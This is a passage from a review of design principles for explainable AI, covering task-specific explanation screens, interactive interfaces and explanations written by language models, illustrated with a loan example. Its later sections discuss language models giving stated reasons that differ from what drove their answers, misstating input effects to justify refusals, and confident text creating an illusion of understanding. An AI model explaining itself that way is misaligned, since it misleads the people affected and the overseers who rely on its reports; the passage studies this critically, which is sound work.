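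The experiment is much smaller than the one on hate speech, but its participants have the training the task requires. A hospital should give their opinion more weight than that of several hundred people recruited online. However, their opinion doesn't show how well they would use the system, because a radiologist can find it easy to follow and still accept a wrong finding from it.

The comparisons by Meske and Bunde, Bezzaoui and colleagues, and Pumplun and colleagues provide the best evidence in this group because each included a version without explanations. In two of them, the results favoured explanations, and the participants in both had experience of the work. This fits the idea that explanations are more welcome when judging cases is part of someone's role, but three studies with different designs cannot establish it.

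### What recurs and what the task changes

Despite their different subjects, the projects recommend much the same things on a screen:

| Task | Input | Reason | Confidence | Past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | The post | Highlighted words | A percentage | The author's earlier hate speech and the actions taken against it |
| Disinformation | The comment | A written explanation and highlighted passages | A percentage, in one version | None |
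| Bank fraud | The transaction | Influential inputs and rules | A probability | Similar and dissimilar transactions |
| Skin lesions | The image | An explanation with guidance on how to read it | A probability and general performance figures | The patient's earlier diagnoses and other patients' cases |

*Designing effective explainable AI* presents requirements for financial decisions, based on user interviews. They include showing the five most influential inputs, with colours for positive and negative contributions, and three to six similar past cases. The agreement is not entirely independent, since Bunde and Meske worked on both the hate-speech and the skin-lesion principles.

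The case for these elements is mostly practical. People need the input to check the reason against it, and a reason without a confidence score may make a doubtful classification look certain. However, these studies tested only the reason separately with users. Bezzaoui and colleagues came close to testing confidence too, and found no significant difference in any rating when they added a confidence score to the explanation.

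Design principles for explainable AI depend largely on the task. Moderators need a way to remove a post or warn its author, while patients need to know whether to see a specialist. Because fraudsters look for weaknesses in a detection system, Cirqueira and colleagues recommend showing investigators the cases that deceive it. Dermatologists face no such adversary, so the DIAnA principles call only for general figures about the software's performance.

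Past cases are the clearest example of a feature that can serve different purposes in different tasks. A bank investigator who sees similar transactions learns about the model, for example that it treats every large transfer from a new device as suspicious. A physician who compares images of one lesion over several years learns about the disease. If the system also displays its earlier scores, the designer must make sure they all come from the same version of the model, because otherwise a rise from 20% to 60% could reflect a software update rather than a change in the lesion.

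Seeing an author's history may help a moderator choose between a warning and a ban, but it can also make a harmless post look worse than it is. The risk is greater if the history counts posts that the model flagged but no moderator confirmed. At the error rate in Meske and Bunde's test, someone who had written 100 harmless posts would have about five wrongly flagged as hate speech, and the next moderator would see those flags in a chart beside the new post.

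## Principles for interactive explanations suited to different users

Even a principle written for a single task has to serve different users. A new loan officer may need to learn how the model treats debt, while an experienced colleague may only want to know why a particular score looks odd. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explanation User Interfaces* that there is no "typical" user and that one person's requirements change over time.

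What users need from an explanation can change within one session. Mueller and colleagues describe a simulated diagnosis system whose explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or its diagnosis was changing. Explanations of single decisions made users more satisfied at the time, while general explanations of the system affected how well they felt they understood it in the end.

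A fixed explanation also has to favour some purposes over others. Chromik and Butz (2021), in *Human-XAI Interaction*, repeat a list of seven goals, including persuading users, speeding up their decisions and letting them question and correct the system. An explanation short enough to speed up a loan officer's work may omit the figure the officer needs to challenge the score.

According to *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), an explanation becomes interactive when users' actions can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests.

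### Four principles for the interface

Chromik and Butz searched a computer science library in December 2020 and analysed 91 publications on explanation interfaces. They read these in light of four requirements that Moore and Paris had proposed for expert systems, and derived one principle from each requirement.

"Complementary naturalness" means adding ordinary sentences to a chart. One interface for a criminal justice model had a switch that turned a visual explanation into full sentences. A chess study in the review supports combining the two, since players improved with highlighting and written reasons but not with highlighting alone. Such text is recommended partly because it sounds like a human explainer, but this makes an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful to the model. In another study in the review, even empty explanations gave users a sense of understanding.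 Designers can reduce the risk of plausible but inaccurate text by generating the sentences from the chart's figures, though this is harder to guarantee when a language model writes them.

Under the principle of "responsiveness through progressive disclosure", a system shows a brief explanation first and more detail when the user asks. In a music recommender, a "Why?" button opened a simple bar chart, and a second button opened a scatter plot comparing several recommendations. The bank's officer might first see the score and the largest contribution, then open the full table. People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and therefore in how much detail they will tolerate.

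The principle "Flexibility through multiple ways to explain" means offering several explanation methods so that users can check one against another. One interface in the review showed feature attributions and counterfactual rules in parallel.

The fourth principle, "sensitivity to the mind and context", is that designers should fit explanations to what users believe and are doing, an idea similar to the personalised interface of Herm and colleagues. In one system for reading chest X-rays, physicians in a hurry could switch on an "urgent" mode that showed only high-confidence explanations. Other systems infer what the user needs. In a collaborative game, an AI partner estimated what the human player believed and interrupted when a wrong move put the shared goal out of reach.

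All four principles are worded as advice to "consider" something, so almost any interface complies with them. They also lack most of what Gregor and colleagues ask of a principle, such as a context and a specific aim. Chromik and Butz observed the principles in existing work but did not test them. None of the 91 publications combined all four in one interface.

### Material for working out how a system behaves

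Mueller and colleagues argue that people try to make sense of an AI system whatever it shows them, so designers should supply material that helps them do this well. Education research supports this approach by showing that explaining something to oneself can be an effective way to learn it.

Their Self-Explanation Scorecard sorts this material into eight levels. The loan examples are invented:

| Level | What the system offers | In the loan case |
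|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | The score of 0.55 |
| 2. Features | Parts of the input that the AI analysed | Debt and missed payments, highlighted on the form |
| 3. Successes | Cases the AI handled well | Borrowers whose defaults the model predicted |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how it works | A page on the training data and inputs |
| 5. AI reasoning | How it weighs information or applies rules | The curve that relates debt to risk |
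| 6. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Low-risk borrowers who defaulted |
| 7. Comparisons | Similar or contrasting cases | The applicant beside someone who scored 0.45 |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for its errors, or tools for finding them | A note that income figures lag behind job changes |

Mueller and colleagues expect higher levels to give users more relevant information in general, but they don't claim that a higher level always works better. They value failures because these show users where a system's competence ends, which a table of contributions does not. The bank could supply only some of these failures, because it can find its mistakes among the loans it granted but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

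Xuan and colleagues found that users can also explain a system to themselves incorrectly. A training screen could catch some of these errors by having officers predict the score of an altered application before the score is shown.

Mueller and colleagues also list principles about timing. A system should try to recognise when something has surprised the user, since surprises make people want an explanation, as Gregor and Benbasat also found. It need not repeat an explanation the user has already learned unless the model or the data have changed.

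### IXAII, step by step

Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch (2025), in *IXAII*, built a prototype that lets users choose among explanations from four methods:

- LIME creates many altered copies of a case, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula in which the copies closest to the original count most. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.
- SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, as in the loan table.
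- Anchors produces an if-then rule.
- DiCE generates several different counterfactuals.

To keep attention on the interface, the researchers used a small, well-known dataset in which a model classifies irises from the length and width of their sepals and petals. A session could run as follows:

1. The user selects one of five perspectives: developer, user, business entity, regulatory entity or affected party. The system recommends a view for each.
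2. A data tab shows the flower's measurements and their possible ranges, the possible classifications, and typical measurements for each.
3. With the help of a guide, the user chooses a question: how certain the model is, why it chose this type of iris, why not another, what it would predict if a measurement changed, or which measurements would produce a different result.
4. The user chooses a format, such as text, a formal rule, a table or a chart, and can switch at any time.

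The five views are meant to give each group only what is relevant to it. The research behind them suggests that lay users prefer explanations of single cases, people with more machine learning expertise use global explanations more often, and experts move between the two. Speckmann and colleagues say much less about how a regulator's view should differ from a business manager's.

Three experts and four lay users each took part in an interview lasting one to two hours. The overall impression was very positive. One lay user without prior knowledge answered most of the exercise questions unaided, and another praised the guide. Two experts thought developers needed more ways to explore the data, and the third said lay users would need more context.

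These interviews are good for finding faults in an interface, and users' confusion over the names of the explanation types led to clearer names. But the interviews provide little evidence for the five views, because all three experts held doctorates in information systems and none spoke as a regulator or a business manager. Classifying irises also affects nobody who might want to contest the result.

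In *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) compared explanations from the same four methods using loan applications. Participants rated the explanations about equally for satisfaction, trust and understandability, but the rules from Anchors helped participants guess the model's predictions in other cases. Eye tracking suggested these rules also took less mental effort, whereas DiCE's counterfactuals could take a lot. Users who choose the explanation they like best may therefore not get the most useful one.

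### A loan interface for lay users

For a design science project described in the same dissertation, Meza Martínez and Mädche (2023), in *Designing Interactive Explainable AI Systems for Lay Users*, derived two meta-requirements. An interactive system should explain its decisions in non-technical terms, and it should let users request more information if the explanation is not enough. Four principles follow:

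- Explain the individual decision.
- Disclose the factors behind it and their relative weights.
- Show the most important factors first, with details of the others on request.
- Let users change the inputs and see how the decision changes.

The second principle responds to earlier research in which people were frustrated by counterfactuals that did not reveal which factors mattered most.

The prototype uses SHAP to explain loan decisions. It shows each feature's contribution either in a cascade of bars or in a treemap, where larger boxes mean larger contributions. Users can hover over the smaller boxes for details. The what-if function stays off until the user clicks "Modify". The user can then change a value, see the new decision and request a new explanation.

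Twenty-one students each reviewed eight applications, using one of five versions of the system. Of the 12 who had the what-if function, nine called it easy to use and eight said it helped them understand the decisions. All nine students with the treemap said the explanations helped them understand, as did most of the eight with the bars.

Several participants complained that they could not make sense of SHAP's baseline, the average prediction. The baseline appeared as 0.35 for rejected applications and 0.65 for approved ones because the designers had switched to showing the probability of whichever decision the system made. One participant objected that applicants cannot change some of their personal details. Four asked for global explanations, which the first principle leaves out. Two who had only the what-if function wanted to see the weights as well.

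These last complaints give some support to combining methods. But the study cannot show that interactivity improved understanding, because each version had only four or five participants and none had a purely static explanation. Meza Martínez planned a larger quantitative experiment for the second design cycle.

### What interaction demands of the software

Each control on the screen requires something of the software behind it. Labarta and colleagues set out these requirements in X-SYS, a reference architecture, meaning a reusable plan of a system's components and how they work together. The first two columns below come from their examples, and the third applies them to the bank:

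| User's action | What the software needs | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Compare cases or models | Stored versions of models and data | Two applicants' scores must come from the same model |
| Explore "what if" | Fast recalculation and checks on the inputs | Nobody can enter a negative debt |
| Return to earlier work | Logs and saved sessions with access control | An officer can reopen the explanation behind a disputed refusal |

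Labarta and colleagues organise the architecture around scalability, traceability, adaptability and responsiveness. Responsiveness is hard to achieve because a delay of more than about a second interrupts a user's train of thought. Computing exact SHAP values for 18 inputs, the number in the lay-user prototype, covers 2¹⁸ = 262,144 input combinations, so a system that updates explanations as the user moves a slider will usually have to approximate the values.

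X-SYS separates the interface, the explanation methods, the model and the data into services. A fifth component directs requests among them, controls access and keeps records. Developers can then replace an explanation method without rebuilding the interface.

SemanticLens, a demonstration of the plan, lets users search for concepts inside an image model and strengthen or suppress the components that respond to them. It does the slow calculations in advance. In one example, a model misclassified an image of a melanoma because someone had added the word "regular" to it. Suppressing a component that responded to text restored the correct diagnosis. Such a tool suits developers, who can act on what they find.

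So far, only SemanticLens demonstrates the architecture, and Labarta and colleagues have not measured the architecture's four qualities under realistic loads. They say researchers still need to find out whether interactive systems improve users' understanding enough to justify the added complexity.

### Do interaction and adaptation help?

In *What is the focus of XAI in UI design?*, Lei, He and Zeng (2024) tried to rank the four principles of Chromik and Butz. Nineteen people with no experience of explainable systems used four web prototypes, one for each principle, in which a chatbot explained a fictional diagnosis of coronary heart disease.

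Participants compared the prototypes in pairs on five criteria and compared the criteria with each other, using a scale up to 9. The researchers converted these judgements into weights that add up to 1. For instance, one participant rated trust as 5 times as important as satisfaction, 4 times as important as persuasiveness, and 3 times as important as either efficiency or understandability. Including a 1 for trust compared with itself, the fifth root of 1 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 is 2.83. Dividing this by the sum of the fifth roots for all five criteria gives trust a weight of about 0.44.

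| Principle | Overall weight | On trust | On efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.330 | 0.358 | 0.105 |
| Flexibility | 0.301 | 0.340 | 0.276 |
| Responsiveness | 0.214 | 0.196 | 0.206 |
| Naturalness | 0.155 | 0.107 | 0.414 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is the best principle for non-expert users, but their study is too small to support this. If 11 of 19 people preferred one design to another, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider population would run from about 34% to 80%. Sensitivity's lead also depends on the averaging method. Lei and colleagues calculated the overall weights person by person. Combining the group's average weights instead gives nearly equal results, 0.324 for sensitivity and 0.322 for flexibility.

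Each principle had only one prototype, and the sensitivity prototype also had a different story, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Its patient had recovered from heart disease and now faced a recurrence. The chatbot offered comfort as well as an explanation, and participants may have liked the comfort. The researchers had also written the patient's history, so the result is little evidence that a system can work out what a real user needs.

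Plain text, however, came first for efficiency by a wide margin, and two participants considered anything beyond a correct text a waste of time. Lei and colleagues note that efficiency may matter more to people who use a system often, such as loan officers.

Other studies show both benefits and drawbacks of giving users more to do. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, a 2025 study of explanations for image recognition, twelve participants said that filtering made explanations less overwhelming. Twelve also found it overwhelming to edit images and watch the explanations change, although six used this to correct a misreading. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. According to Chromik and Butz, an interface that let people adjust the inputs to a university admissions model improved comprehension, but it took them longer.

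*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people found errors in a language model's reasoning more accurately with interactive formats, with no significant difference in time.

A good static design can also do better than an interactive one. *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026) concerns treatment timelines, not AI explanations, but it separates the effect of redesign from that of interactivity. Readers answered 82% of questions correctly with the original timeline, 87% with a redesigned static one and 81% with an interactive one. They also took longer with the interactive version, at 32 seconds per question compared with 26 for the static redesign. Designers should therefore compare new controls with the best static screen available.

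### When two methods disagree

Designers who offer several explanations for flexibility assume that the explanations will support each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

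The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Suppose SHAP ranks debt first and missed payments second for the refused applicant, while LIME ranks missed payments first and income second. For k = 2, the two rankings share one of their top two inputs, so feature agreement is 1/2. Rank agreement is 0 because it also requires the shared input to be in the same position.

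Both explanations could still be right. If risk rises steeply up to a debt of £10,000 and then levels off, an applicant who owes £15,000 may get a large SHAP contribution for debt, because the score is well above what it would be with an average debt. LIME may give debt a coefficient near zero, because a slightly larger or smaller debt would hardly change the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements have similar causes, and advises checking that two methods measure the same thing, from the same baseline and with enough precision, before treating their disagreement as real.

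Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed on tabular, text and image data, and that the disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs than on reoffending data with seven. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Applicants who have been refused credit are unlikely to resolve such conflicts any better.

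*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would make a screen less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *XALIGN* (2026) instead shows analysts where methods conflict, as a sign to look more closely before acting. That makes sense for developers, who can run the checks. For applicants, the bank should probably choose one method for each question and display the question, such as "what raised your score above average?", beside the answer.

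*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can explain models differently even when they make the same predictions. If a bank replaced one such model with another, an applicant could receive the same refusal for apparently different reasons.

### What tailoring can hide

A provider that tailors an explanation also decides what to leave out. A refused loan application has many valid counterfactuals, or changes that would have reversed the decision, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines how a provider could select the ones that suit it. For example, a bank could tell every refused applicant to reduce their debt and never show that a different postcode would have reversed some of the refusals.

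Well-intentioned tailoring carries a similar risk. The physicians' urgent mode removes low-confidence explanations, but these may be about the patients who most need a second look. If affected parties are shown only "relevant" information, the designer has to know what an applicant might contest.

Letting users choose does not fully solve this, because they have to suspect that something is missing before they look for it. In two online experiments, Meza Martínez showed people explanations from a loan system that favoured men. Whether they perceived the bias depended partly on how alert they were to gender discrimination. People who are less alert may also be less likely to open a screen that would reveal the bias.

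A safer design would show every user the same core information, such as the inputs the model used, its confidence and a note of what the explanation leaves out, and tailor only the rest. If the system also logged which explanations each person received, as X-SYS would allow, an auditor could check whether some groups of applicants regularly saw less information than others.

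## Principles for explanations written by generative AI

Designers used to prepare each tailored version of an explanation in advance, but a large language model can write a new version for every reader. Language models can contribute to explanations in several ways, and a principle that suits one use may be risky for another.

Suppose the bank gives a language model the table of SHAP contributions behind the score of 0.55 and has it write the refusal letter. The language model then puts another model's explanation into words, and anyone at the bank can check the letter against the table.

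The bank could instead give a language model its lending guidelines and ask why large debts make a loan risky. The answer would explain the recommendation from domain knowledge. The bank can check this answer against the guidelines, but the guidelines don't show how the scoring model used the applicant's debt.

The bank could instead drop the scoring model and have the language model read the application, make the decision and explain it. The bank would then have no table to compare the explanation with.

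### The "Explanatory AI" principles

Meske and colleagues developed principles for what they call Explanatory AI, which they want to complement conventional XAI. In their account, conventional XAI explains how a model arrived at an output, while Explanatory AI should tell users why a recommendation makes sense in their work. For example, a loan officer might keep a report for the regulator on the inputs that influenced a decision, and use a generated narrative to explain the decision to the applicant.

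The researchers interviewed six nursing staff who work in home care in Germany and differ in qualifications and first language, and also observed them during their shifts. One asked for "phrasing aids" because untrained colleagues hesitate to document anything, another had learned most from videos, and a third wanted translations. The six AI experts, recruited from the researchers' own network, complained that XAI tools produce too many plots and warned that generated explanations might contain made-up information or tell users what they want to hear.

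The researchers combined these interviews with theories of explanation to derive five meta-requirements, each with two design principles. They illustrated each pair with a mock-up of a phone app for nurses:

| Meta-requirement | Design principles | Mock-up |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive sense-making | Suit the explanation to its purpose; use domain knowledge and reasoning | Wound care, with buttons for "Help me now" and "Teach me why" |
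| Dynamic narrative interaction | Structure explanations as coherent narratives; allow dialogue | An assistant that drafts a care note and asks for the missing blood pressure |
| Contextual plausibility | Give reasons grounded in the domain; check more strictly as the stakes rise | A warning about two medicines, checked against a drug database and the patient's blood test |
| Personalised adaptation | Adapt to the user's expertise, language and culture; offer several formats | Simplified instructions for a trainee, in Hindi or English |
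| Cognitive load management | Reveal detail in layers; filter for relevance | A shift handover that lists urgent cases first |

No users or outside experts evaluated the mock-ups, and nobody has built a working system from the principles. Meske and colleagues say they have no evidence that Explanatory AI improves comprehension, decisions or safety.

The interviews give good reasons to use plain language and short texts. They give weaker support for the researchers' conclusion that fidelity to the algorithm is the wrong goal for these users. The researchers base this conclusion on the fact that no nurse asked how an algorithm works, but a nurse with no interest in algorithms may still want the stated reason for a recommendation to be the real one.

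Some staff felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation", even without fully understanding the system's logic. Meske and colleagues take this as a reason to give less information. It could equally point to the danger that confident wording reassures people whether or not they have understood.

### What a simplification may leave out

To guard against this, Meske and colleagues distinguish five qualities of an explanation:

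| Criterion | Question | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it make sense to the user? | Does the applicant find the reason believable? |
| Fidelity | Does it match the evidence it claims to represent? | Did the inputs it names really raise the score? |
| Truthfulness | Is it factually correct? | Are the applicant's debts as the letter states them? |
| Domain validity | Does it agree with accepted professional knowledge? | Would lenders agree that such debts make default more likely? |
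| Actionability | Does it support a responsible, informed decision? | Can the applicant decide whether to contest the refusal or reapply? |

The requirements for fidelity depend on the system. If a language model puts another model's explanation into words, the factors it presents as decisive must have been decisive for that model. If the language model explains from domain knowledge, its claims must be traceable to the sources it used.

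The researchers' rule for simplification follows from fidelity. A system may omit detail, or describe things more coarsely if it signals that it is doing so, but it must never assert a reason that the evidence does not support. In the loan case, this sentence would be acceptable:

> Your application scored above our risk limit, mainly because of your debt and your missed payments.

It leaves out the baseline, the figures and the applicant's income. But both of the inputs it names raised the score, and without either contribution the total would have been below 0.50. This sentence would be misleading:

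> We refused your application because your income is too low.

Income lowered this applicant's score by 0.05. The sentence would still seem plausible, including to lenders, because most people expect income to matter.

A letter that mentions only the missed payments is a harder case. Its contents are true, but debt contributed twice as much, and a reader who expects the bank to follow Grice's maxims will assume that it has named the main reason. Meske and colleagues allow designers to omit secondary factors and leave it to domain experts and the organisation to decide which factors a system must always mention. The bank therefore needs a second rule, such as requiring the letter to name every input that contributed enough to put the score over the threshold. Under that rule, the letter would name both debt and missed payments.

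The principles can also conflict with each other. Under the filtering principle, designers select information by its relevance to the user's goals, not by its importance to the algorithm, which could remove a factor needed for fidelity. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation has a similar problem, since a simplified text may drop a qualification and novices are the least likely to notice. They propose allowing less simplification as the stakes rise and withholding any explanation that the system cannot verify, but they do not specify the thresholds.

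### Putting another model's explanation into words

Language models sometimes misstate whether an input counted for or against a person. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compares AI-written narratives with the SHAP results they describe, including results for a German credit dataset. The narratives almost always gave the predicted probability correctly but were less reliable about the direction of an input's effect. Of the errors about direction, 86% presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

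The credit data produced the lowest average accuracy on this measure, mainly because some values that sound bad, such as having no checking account, counted in an applicant's favour. Some errors arose because a language model followed its prior expectations instead of the SHAP results, and others because it misstated the facts to justify the refusal. Favourable values that sound bad are more common in some groups of applicants than in others, so the errors are too. A bank could therefore send wrong reasons to one group more often than to another, even if the SHAP table was correct for everyone.

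Designers can catch many of these errors automatically. In the system described in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component writes the narrative and another extracts each input's rank, value and direction of influence from it. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for revision. It would flag the sentence about income because income raises the risk in the text but lowers it in the table.

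This check does not test whether the SHAP table describes the scoring model well. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) points out that errors can enter both when an explanation method describes the model and when a language model describes the explanation.

Their own experiment tested how people respond to such text. They showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attack risk and defects in circuit boards. Each person saw all the charts twice, once without text and once with an explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated two statements from 1 to 5. With the text, average agreement that they understood how the prediction model works rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and average trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and they rose most among people who seldom used XAI tools. In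 an earlier sample of 63 people, with texts by the older GPT-4o, the understanding rating rose by 0.43 and the trust rating by 0.30.

Truss and colleagues did not check whether participants had understood anything. Almost all of the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding, but they accept that the text may have helped people understand the charts or its logical tone may have created an "illusion" of understanding.

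The researchers had also instructed the language model to describe how each chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit boards therefore reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in the original study. This scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest in trust. Some participants may simply have trusted the system more after reading that it works. The researchers could have tested this by adding the same accuracy figures to the version without an explanation.

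Truss and colleagues propose four principles. Designers should put concise text beside technical charts, concentrate on the users and charts that need the text most, give the language model information about the task and the model, and consider the risks. Under the last principle, they recommend testing explanations in high-stakes settings with comprehension checks and tasks in which people look for errors. Their study included neither, so it supports putting text beside charts only as a way to make people feel better informed.

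### Answers from a company's documents

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, designed explanations for customer service staff who use a language model to answer technical questions. They held workshops with 13 and 12 service experts and reviewed 107 experimental studies. They then matched seven kinds of human reasoning with seven design features:

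- links to the sources
- colours marking the most influential phrases
- similar cases
- suggested follow-up questions
- missing information that would change the answer
- a confidence score
- a step-by-step account of how the system reached its answer

Their prototype searches 191 help pages, articles and forum posts about a mobile phone provider and sends the relevant passages to GPT-4, which writes the answer. Eight experienced users of generative AI each tried it for about 45 minutes while thinking aloud.

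Participants liked being able to open the sources. They found the similar cases cluttered and the information about what would change the answer repetitive, and some wanted "explanations for the explanations". Some doubted the explanations the language model had generated itself, and asked whom they could trust. Two took agreement between alternative answers as a sign that the original was correct, although a language model can repeat the same mistake.

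Participants remarked that the confidence score was always high, and one worried that it would encourage blind trust. The score also lacks fidelity, because Reinhard and colleagues present it as an indication of accuracy but derive it from cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two texts resemble each other. A help page for the wrong phone could closely resemble the customer's question and so produce a wrong answer with a high score.

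The study is useful for identifying features that confuse people, but it cannot show which features help them catch wrong answers, because the researchers made no quantitative comparison and none of the eight participants worked in customer service.

### Explanations built from users' own reasoning

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) began with how people already judge a case. They asked ten people to assess online product reviews, some of them fake, and describe what made them suspicious. Participants tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and to distrust reviews that were long, contained contradictions or repeatedly urged readers to buy.

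The researchers included these cues in a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0. They instructed the model to classify a review as real or fake, then name at least two or three cues and explain how people perceive them and why they matter. In a second prompt, they requested a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". For one review, the resulting explanation included the detail that the reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

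For six reviews, 166 people compared these explanations with a version that highlighted influential words. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), with these averages:

| Quality | Average | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
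| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The effect size d is the average divided by the spread of the answers, and by convention 0.8 is already large. People clearly preferred the written explanations. However, participants hardly distinguished the qualities other than mental effort, so the table contains less information than it seems to. For example, satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99.

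The comparison favoured the written explanations in other ways. The highlighting came from a different classifier, and in the published example it appears on a copy of the review without capital letters or punctuation. More importantly, ChatGPT had classified every review in the study correctly, so the ratings for trust and decision support do not show how participants would respond to a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict.

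Explaining a verdict through the cues people themselves use is risky because those cues can be wrong. One of the ten interviewees judged a fake review to be real because of its plain English and repeated words. If a classifier made the same mistake, an explanation that cited the plain English would sound right to the people most likely to be fooled.

The contradiction about the presents is a better reason because readers can find it in the review. It is evidence against the review whether or not it influenced ChatGPT's verdict. Naveed and colleagues propose judging explanations on both "model-fit", whether they make the system's decision procedure intelligible and checkable, and "world-fit", whether they connect the decision to evidence people can assess. They did not test model-fit. Their prompt did not aim to reproduce the classifier's logic, and they did not measure how accurately the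 explanations reflect the process that produced an answer, which language model researchers usually call "faithfulness".

### When a model explains its own answer

In the fake-review system, ChatGPT both classified the reviews and gave the reasons, but its stated reasons may not match what drove its classifications. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer, and that asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

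Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the available tests rest on different assumptions and may measure different things, so their results can vary with the task and model. An early study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and dataset, and concluded that self-explanations cannot generally be trusted. More recent findings are mixed.

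The most encouraging results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. If the other models predict 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 80 with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 errors, a normalised gain of 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. Even for the best models, about two thirds of the wrong predictions remained.

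A more direct test is to ask a model how the input would have to change for its answer to change, and then make that change. If a language model had refused the loan and named a smaller debt it would have accepted, the bank could resubmit the application with that debt and see whether the model approves it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models pass such tests much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds no steady improvement beyond a modest level of capability, so designers should test the model they intend to use rather than rely on its size.

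*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) applied a similar idea to quiz questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. A model chose one answer and stated what was missing from the profile of another, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added either the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length to that profile and asked again.

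For one group of three models, adding the fact the model had named as missing changed its choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. When only one of the two additions changed the choice, it was the named fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The difference was not significant for a second group of models, or for the first group when they had six options instead of four. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. These were small models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current ones, but a bank could run the same test on any model whose stated reason for refusing someone is a missing document.

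Stronger models can also write fluent explanations when their judgment is poor. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying a teenager's writing, then revealed the correct answer and asked for their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but when it judged the texts blind in independent sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. Statements such as "I'm uncertain" are also unreliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change of wording can alter what a model reports about its own state even when its functional state stays the same.

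Designers should treat a model's stated reasons as claims to test. The fidelity criterion of Meske and colleagues does not clearly require this, because they exclude the internal computation of the model that writes the explanation. Suppose a language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, then cites a real guideline about debt. Its claims would be traceable to the guideline, as the criterion demands of explanations from domain knowledge, but they would give the applicant a false account of the decision. For systems that explain their own answers, the criterion should also require that changing the stated reason can change the answer.

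### Comprehensible or merely convincing

Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation can be formally faithful to a model and still be useless to the people who receive it. An applicant who cannot read a SHAP chart cannot use it to contest a refusal, however accurate the chart is. The same applies to nurses who read only the first sentence of a long text or who are still learning German. These people can use an explanation only if it is written in fluent, plain language.

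One objection to AI-written explanations is that the qualities that make them readable also make them persuasive, whether or not they are right. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes AI-written narratives as "trust heuristics" that do not help people decide. Meske and colleagues themselves cite research by Papenkordt and colleagues in which numerical explanations could help users spot errors, verbal ones encouraged more reliance, and combining the two increased blind trust. This last finding raises doubts about the advice to put text beside charts.

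The chart study and the fake-review study both measured what people thought of the explanations, so neither can answer this question. A better test would use equally fluent explanations, some faithful and some misleading, for both correct and incorrect decisions. If applicants rated the sentence about income as highly as the one about debt and missed payments, their ratings would not be evidence that they understood why they were refused.

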